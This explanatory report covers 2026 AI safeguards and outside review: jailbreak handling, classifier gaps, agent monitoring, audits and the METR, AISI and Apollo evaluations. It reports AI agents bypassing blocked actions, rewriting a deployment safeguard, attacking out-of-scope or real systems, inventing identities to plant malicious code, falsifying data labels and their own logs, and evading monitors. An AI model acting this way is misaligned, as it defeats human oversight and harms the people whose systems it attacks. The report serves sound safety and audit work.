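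When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer has to block it. Anthropic pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. It can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but a jailbreak that exposes a basic weakness may take weeks or months to fix. One method is to train a classifier on many model-written variations of the attack, which works best against attacks that resemble the original. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

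### Who gets fewer restrictions

Some people have a good reason to ask for what the classifiers block. A vaccine laboratory may need details about a dangerous virus, and a security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Developers handle this with tiered access, which removes some restrictions for approved users.

Anthropic grants exemptions from only certain classifier actions, to organisations that need them for their work and already have a relationship with the company. Staff manually check that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt accounts and can switch the classifiers back on. It also pays vendors to look for stolen access keys for sale, particularly those from exempt organisations, because anyone who used one would also be exempt.

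Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole product in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 is public and has broader classifiers. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's joint effort to secure critical software. Because the difference between the tiers is in the software around the model, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public something close to Mythos 5.

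OpenAI's equivalent for Astra is Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities first, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what evidence an applicant must provide, which makes the programme harder to judge than Anthropic's exemptions. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized agent actions covers all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, so it should still apply to Daybreak Blue members.

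### How hard the safeguards are to break

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers in a public contest on chemical weapons. Contestants had to get acceptable answers to eight questions, and an automatic grader gave them feedback. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

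Anthropic also reports that jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than an unrestricted model's. That evidence is weaker, because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on average. The classifiers Anthropic put into its products were smaller than those in the contest and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to bypass.

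AISI got through OpenAI's safeguards much faster, in about six hours according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks. The two tests suggest that a skilled team can expect to succeed within days, and that the developer then has to notice the jailbreak. They don't show which company has the better safeguards, because they covered different subjects and used different people.

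OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's fixed cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models write the test prompts to break earlier GPT models, so older models are bound to do badly, and some of Astra's lead probably comes from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The tests measure the model alone, without the classifiers around it.

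An attacker can also keep trying. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other layers can flag the account after each failure. Still, the example shows why a model that refuses nine requests in ten needs those layers.

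### Tests with a forbidden shortcut

Refusal tests measure what a model does for a malicious user. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems nobody had asked it to touch. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been running in July, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was off limits. Breaking into that system took real effort, but much less than solving the task.

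OpenAI first reported that Sol tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of the tests. The system card puts the figure at 55.4% at Sol's highest reasoning setting. Astra never tried to reach them, and it solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time. Production safeguards were off or only observing, so the results describe the models' own behaviour, not what a customer would see.

OpenAI ran related tests in more ordinary settings:

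| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The improvement is consistent, but Astra still works around nearly one barrier in five. In one simulated coding task, a safeguard allowed deployments only from reviewed code, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to let its own change through.

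OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the planted-target test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorized actions in general. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a warning that seeing no attempts against two planted services is limited evidence about other situations.

AISI's results support that caution. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. It sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to get malicious code accepted. The system card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so the result can't confirm that Astra is more restrained than Sol.

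Astra often identified the environment as a possible simulation, which it was. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 12% figure is little evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But Claude Mythos 5 had also described its environment as simulated while it was attacking real companies, and AISI is running further experiments to test whether Astra would attack real systems that it mistook for simulations.

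Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also had trouble interpreting good results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Because Astra showed so much awareness of testing and Apollo had only three days to work, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

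### Monitoring that can stop an agent

Because tests can't establish how an agent will behave in every setting, OpenAI also watches agents while they work. OpenAI described its internal system in August 2026:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
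3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step corrects the mistake staff made in June, when they let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. Under the new rule, staff must stop a run after an alert unless they have a reason to let it continue.

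The whole process can take an hour, which is fast compared with the 11 days OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face attack. It may still be too slow to prevent harm like that caused by Mythos 5's malicious package, which was online for only about an hour. Paging people works best as a backup to sandboxes and automatic blocks, which act immediately.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives a company racing its competitors an incentive to monitor less. Until August, OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools.

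When the monitor in OpenAI's public products halts a task, a user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops without that option. Asking the user lets more legitimate work continue, but it depends on people reading the request, which many users of coding agents no longer do.

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the agent's written reasoning. According to Fortune, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to, and its reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

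A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. According to Anthropic's August Risk Report, one monitor read only 0.2% of the exchanges in a large category of internal agent traffic, and ai.rud.is notes that all the cyber incidents behind the report's higher risk rating occurred in that category. If the monitor selected exchanges independently, it would have only an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 exchanges. In another case, an agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff learned of it from the missing jobs. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had since extended monitoring to most other internal agent use and was building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

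### The filter that was off for eleven months

The same Risk Report disclosed a much longer failure in Anthropic's classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

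The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. These platforms had never reported any blocks, so there was no drop in the number for anyone to notice. Anthropic had also left the platforms out of its first Risk Report, in February 2026, because it hadn't considered them a source of risk.

In effect, 50,000 contractors had the exemption that Anthropic otherwise grants only after vetting an organisation by hand. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have kept out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models.

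To check for misuse of the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from authorized red-team exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-team conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-team conversations, of which there were 378 by subtraction, because a malicious contractor would have had good reason to seek red-teaming work. If the 30 came from that group and five of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days. Anthropic also argued that most conversations were too short to help much with a weapon.

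Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps exist. A simple test could have caught this gap. If a developer tests every route to the model daily with a harmless request that the classifiers should always block, a missing block shows up within 24 hours. The test has to include routes that the developer considers internal, because people tend to create exceptions there.

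A second incident on the contractor platforms supports this. Some contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### The June 2026 suspension

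Access controls can also be too crude to apply a restriction to the right people. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

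CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the US order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still disabled both models for all customers, saying it did so to ensure compliance. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, the company said it could not reliably restrict access by nationality in real time.

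That explanation is plausible, because an account can reveal an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A French engineer working in Texas looks like any other customer there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would require collecting identity documents from a huge number of people and would create a new database for thieves to target.

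Anthropic understood the order as a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic says the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details. Insurance Journal reports that the government may also have been worried about theft of the model's weights. Blocking foreign customers would do little to prevent theft, since customers never receive the weights, but blocking foreign employees might help.

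Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models because of them would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process. The argument is convincing for the jailbreak Anthropic described. It would not cover a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, because Fable 5's weights without the classifiers are the model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

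The suspension was temporary, and by August ai.rud.is was describing Fable 5 as the publicly released version. A developer could prepare for a similar order by building narrower controls, such as a list of organisations that have verified their own staff and agreed to restrict access. The aim would be for hospitals and security teams on the list to keep access when others lose it.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

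Even accurate safeguards mostly block legitimate requests when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send a million security-related requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the requests it blocks would be legitimate.

Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Astra's system card reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often than earlier models. But OpenAI measured this on the model alone, and the classifiers and monitors add their own mistakes.

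Limits on access and use hinder security defenders most because defenders, like attackers, search code for flaws and test whether those flaws are exploitable. As Anthropic described it, the request that led to the June order is one that a careful programmer might make every day.

Strict filters are easier to justify in biology because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses. A narrow filter therefore inconveniences few users, and a developer can vet those users individually. The harm is also harder to reverse, since an epidemic, unlike a software flaw, can't be fixed with an update.

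The benefit of restricting a model to prevent hacking depends on what attackers could use instead. One practitioner, writing at ai.rud.is, considers GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, restricting Mythos 5 mainly hurts people who follow the rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that advanced hacking ability will almost certainly spread worldwide, and treats the current lead as time for defenders to prepare. On that view, even a temporary restriction is worth having, provided that defenders get access in the meantime.

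Limiting Astra's most advanced abilities to vetted defenders at first was reasonable, since the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser. The weak point of tiered access is deciding who qualifies. A large bank can show an established relationship and a record of compliance, while a volunteer who maintains a library that thousands of companies depend on may have neither. AI developers could accept other evidence from these volunteers, such as proof that they control the project, and let them use the restricted abilities only on its code.

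## What third-party security reviewers check

Most of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from the companies that built them. A company can be wrong about its own systems, as Anthropic was for the eleven months when its biological classifiers blocked nothing on its contractor platforms. A third-party security reviewer is an outside person or firm that examines whether security measures exist, work and meet their objectives. Companies use the term "independent review" for very different kinds of work, some of which could not have found a fault like the classifier failure.

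### Five kinds of outside review

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can conclude | What the reviewer can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | Policies, records and samples of evidence | The company follows the procedures it described, on the systems in scope | Those procedures would stop a particular attacker |
| Review of a control design | Plans, threat models and the engineers' explanations | The control should meet its objective if the company builds it as planned | The company built it that way |
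| Penetration test or red team | Live systems, from an attacker's position | A particular way in exists | No other way in exists |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs and staff accounts of one event | What happened, and sometimes why | How common such events are |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal systems and staff, over months | Whether daily practice matches public commitments | Anything about the areas they had no time or skill to examine |

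In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic lists four certifications and attestations that required audits: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a set period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certification covers the company's system for managing security, including how the company identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, and CSA STAR Level 2 covers cloud services.

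In a security certification audit, the company defines which systems are covered, and for SOC 2 it also writes the description of its controls. If that description says a manager must approve every exception to the application allowlist, the auditor might check 25 exceptions, find 25 approvals and report no fault. The company may still have 300 properly approved exceptions, any one of which could be enough for an intruder. Certification is good evidence that the company has a working security department, but weak evidence that a criminal gang couldn't steal the model weights, because SOC 2 and similar standards don't test for that.

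Anthropic also had outsiders audit its initial design for the ASL-3 controls, and says they made important suggestions for improving it. It did not name the auditors or describe the suggestions. A design review is most useful early, when fixing a mistake means changing the design rather than rebuilding the network. But it would not have caught the misconfigured test environments at Irregular, since those were designed to have no internet access.

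Penetration testers and red teams attack the real systems, so they can find mistakes in them. Anthropic says it uses both regularly, along with a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but its report doesn't include the results. A successful break-in is hard to dispute. To interpret a failed one, a reader needs to know how long the testers had, how skilled they were and what the company put off limits. Two weeks of failed attempts by a small firm, for example, would be weak evidence that the systems could keep out a state.

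### Reviewing an allowlist, step by step

Application allowlisting is a good subject for an outside review because the reviewer can test it directly and without touching the weights. Suppose a developer claims that every laptop from which staff can reach the weights blocks unapproved programs. A reviewer could check the claim in eight steps (the numbers are invented):

1. Obtain the list of devices with model access. The developer first has to say which kind of access it means, in this case access to the weights. The reviewer then asks for the login records of the servers that hold the weights instead of relying on the official inventory. The records show 412 laptops.
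2. Compare that list with the devices enrolled in the allowlisting system. The system knows 400 of the laptops, and 9 of those are only in monitoring mode. The reviewer has not tested anything yet and already knows that 21 of the 412, about 5%, would run an unapproved program.
3. Read the rules. The reviewer looks for entries that approve everything from one publisher, everything in a folder that ordinary users can write to, or everything that an approved compiler produces. It also matters whether the rules cover scripts, and who can change them.
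4. Run a harmless unapproved program on a random sample of the remaining 391 laptops. The program only records that it ran. The reviewer should write it for the occasion, because antivirus software might recognise an old test file and block it, and the allowlist would get the credit. The reviewer also picks the laptops, so that the company can't offer its tidiest ones.
5. List the exceptions with their age, scope, owner and reason. Asking the owners of the ten oldest whether they still need them usually takes less than a day and tests whether anybody reviews exceptions at all.
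6. Check that alerts reach someone. Each blocked launch in step 4 should have left a record. The reviewer doesn't tell the security team when the test will happen, and afterwards asks who saw the records, when, and what they decided. The last question is important because OpenAI's staff did see the alert in June 2026 and let the test continue.
7. Report the date, the number of laptops tested, how the reviewer chose them, each failure, and which attacks the test represents.
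8. Retest after the company has made repairs. The reviewer tests the laptops that failed and also draws a new random sample, since a company can fix the machines named in a report and leave the cause alone.

A certification auditor might do only steps 3 and 5. If a developer had to choose, I would prioritize steps 1 and 2, because they let a reviewer find gaps by comparing two lists, without relying on luck.

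### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the reviewer tests 59 laptops in step 4 and all of them block the program. If 5% of the laptops would have let it run, the chance of this result is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A clean result would therefore occur less than one time in twenty if the true failure rate were 5% or more. The reviewer can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the laptops fail. For any number n of tested laptops that all pass, the highest failure rate p that the reviewer can't rule out satisfies

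(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which makes p roughly 3 divided by n.

| Laptops tested, all passing | Failure rate the reviewer can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one laptop out of 59 runs the program, the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%. To bring the limit back to 5%, the reviewer would have to test 93 laptops in total with only that one failure.

The result also applies only to the group the reviewer sampled from, which in the example was the 391 laptops that were supposed to enforce the rules. Fewer than 5% of those is at most 19, and the reviewer already knew of 21 other laptops that were open. The total is therefore between 21 and 40 of the 412 laptops, or up to about 10%. A company that published only "59 out of 59 passed" would be telling the truth but giving a much better impression.

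Reviewers can reasonably test a sample when a company has thousands of ordinary laptops. If only 50 laptops can access the model weights, reviewers should test all 50, because an attacker who can try several laptops benefits from even a small gap in coverage. Reviewers should test separately for attacks that use approved programs.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was still running. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

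The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board the agents had built. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation needs complete records, staff interviews, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the records and interviews on that list.

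The investigation was limited to seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the dates and added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. The investigation did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate, so the report is not evidence that OpenAI's containment is now sound.

Within its scope, the investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, with stealing the answers secondary. Within hours they had worked out how to generate correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

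The agents studied how to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the runs contained false entries, where an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no agent erase its past records. But they couldn't rule out that agents had done so, which should worry reviewers because logs are most of their evidence. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

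The investigators checked how complete their data was, using a method other reviewers could copy. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the run that produced each one. From this they estimated that their records included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages and a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

Reading all the evidence was a bigger problem. Many of the runs were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Three people with six days probably had no alternative, but the company under review therefore supplied the evidence, the tool for reading it, and about $400,000 of free computing to run that tool.

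OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could say whether the removals mattered, and wrote that none did except where noted. I find one footnote more troubling. In it, they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some choices during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. I believe them, but an air-accident investigator doesn't have to worry about this, because the airline has no say in whether there is an investigation.

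### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic said it was planning an independent METR review of the incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems. No findings appear to have been published by early November. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no such report, but the list also omits the OpenAI investigation, so it is only weak evidence that the review hasn't been published. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* treats the inquiry into the hacking incidents as separate from the report METR released that day.

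METR has published several other reviews of Anthropic. The closest to a security review was in March, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found new flaws. The two groups have not yet verified OpenAI's fixes.

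METR's reviews of Anthropic's two Risk Reports assessed risks other than theft of the model weights. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. In October and November, METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. The outside tests that OpenAI reported for Astra, by AISI and Apollo Research, examined the model's behaviour and the safeguards on its use rather than the security of its weights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess misalignment.

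The November review shows what reviewers can find with better access. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data, and METR read the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer with only the public version could have criticised its reasoning but not discovered the understatement.

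### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines embedded evaluators as reviewers with access comparable to an employee's, who follow models through training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

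METR followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish freely.

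These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic can ask for removals only in defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that banks get whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure, while six people with an employee's access get as many documents as an employee does and will miss whatever they don't have time to read. John Strand of Black Hills Information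 Security was far more positive and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

Krell is right about coverage, but six people can still settle narrow questions. The allowlist review above would need two or three people, though nobody seems to have asked for it. Anthropic listed Accenture's tasks as evaluating and attacking models, assessing alignment and testing safeguards, and METR also specializes in how models behave. Protecting the weights requires specialists in corporate networks, who may have to come from elsewhere.

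### What rules and pledges require

Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code of Practice asks for independent external validation of security "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company makes that judgment first, so any developer with a large security team could argue that its expertise is adequate. The AI Office can still question the judgment when it reads the Model Report. Independent review can help even when a company has the expertise. Anthropic had plenty of skilled people during the months when its filters were off on the contractor platforms, and an outsider who asked for a list of every route to the model might have noticed what they overlooked.

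US state legislators have also taken up audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, the California bill would make AI auditors enroll with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not oblige any developer to hire an auditor. An audit law improves security most if it also specifies who chooses the auditor, which systems the auditor may test, and who may read the findings.

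Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord and the embedded-evaluator pledges are voluntary, and the accord has no legal force. By early November, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge, using evaluators it chose itself.

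### Who pays, and who grants access

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find.

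The letter doesn't rule out payment, which seems right. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and the system mostly works because other rules bind the accountants. A consultancy will find the condition on other business harder to meet. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it more clients to please.

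METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though it accepts free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says in response that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Money may matter less than access, because a reviewer whom a company never invites back can't do the work, whoever funds it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI couldn't test the model even though it is a government body that doesn't need Anthropic's money.

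### Secret findings and old ones

Companies keep most security findings confidential, so the public has to trust that the reviewer found little or that the company fixed what the reviewer found. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report on similar grounds, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

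The case for secrecy is strong while a flaw is still open and weaker once the company has repaired it, but it never justifies withholding the basic facts of a review. A company can publish how many laptops a reviewer tested, how many failed, how old the oldest exception was, and whether the reviewer has confirmed the repairs, while giving attackers almost nothing useful. Statements like METR's about what a company removed would also help and take little effort, provided the reviewer can complain in public.

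Findings also go out of date. OpenAI repaired its package service on 5 July 2026 and agents were on the internet again on 8 July, so a review completed on the 6th would have been accurate for about two days. An annual audit is too infrequent to track changes this fast. It would be better for the company to run the test program automatically on every managed laptop each week, and for the outside reviewer to check the results against their own sample once or twice a year and after any large change. Embedded evaluators could watch for changes between those checks.

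### When the reviewer is the risk

Giving a reviewer access to a model also gives attackers another way to reach it. METR disclosed on 31 August that, in two incidents earlier in the year, attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards would have been much worse. The tests at Irregular had already shown that a reviewer's own environment can be the source of harm.

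The first protection is to give reviewers only the access they need to answer their question. Someone who reviews an allowlist needs the device lists, the rules and permission to run a test program, but never the weights. Anthropic's decision to give METR's staff company laptops also helps, because those laptops can have the same controls as everyone else's. However, a company that manages a reviewer's laptop could see what the reviewer is looking at.

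Anthropic's August rules for outside testers cover the sealed sandboxes, pre-test checks and live monitoring that it also adopted for its own work. They apply to every organisation that uses its own software or environment to test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, but not to customers of the ordinary, safeguarded models. Before a long series of tests, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The monitor must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must be given the limits of the exercise. Anthropic is preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5.

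Anthropic asked testers to commit to these practices but described no inspection to check compliance, even though the Irregular incidents began with an unchecked assumption between two companies. The rules also focus mostly on keeping a model contained and cover intruders much less. Anthropic already has a fuller list for partners that host its models, which under ASL-3 need controls such as multi-factor authentication, second reviews of code, protections against insiders, access logs and penetration tests. Testers who hold keys to an unreleased model should meet most of the same requirements.

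Strict rules can also limit what a reviewer learns. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access, watched what it did, and so learned that the model would act against real people and organisations. A sealed sandbox and a monitor that ended the run at the first step out of bounds would have prevented the harm, but AISI would have learned less about how far the model would go. Simulated internet services, like those AISI later used for Astra, recover some of that information, as long as the model doesn't work out that they are simulated.
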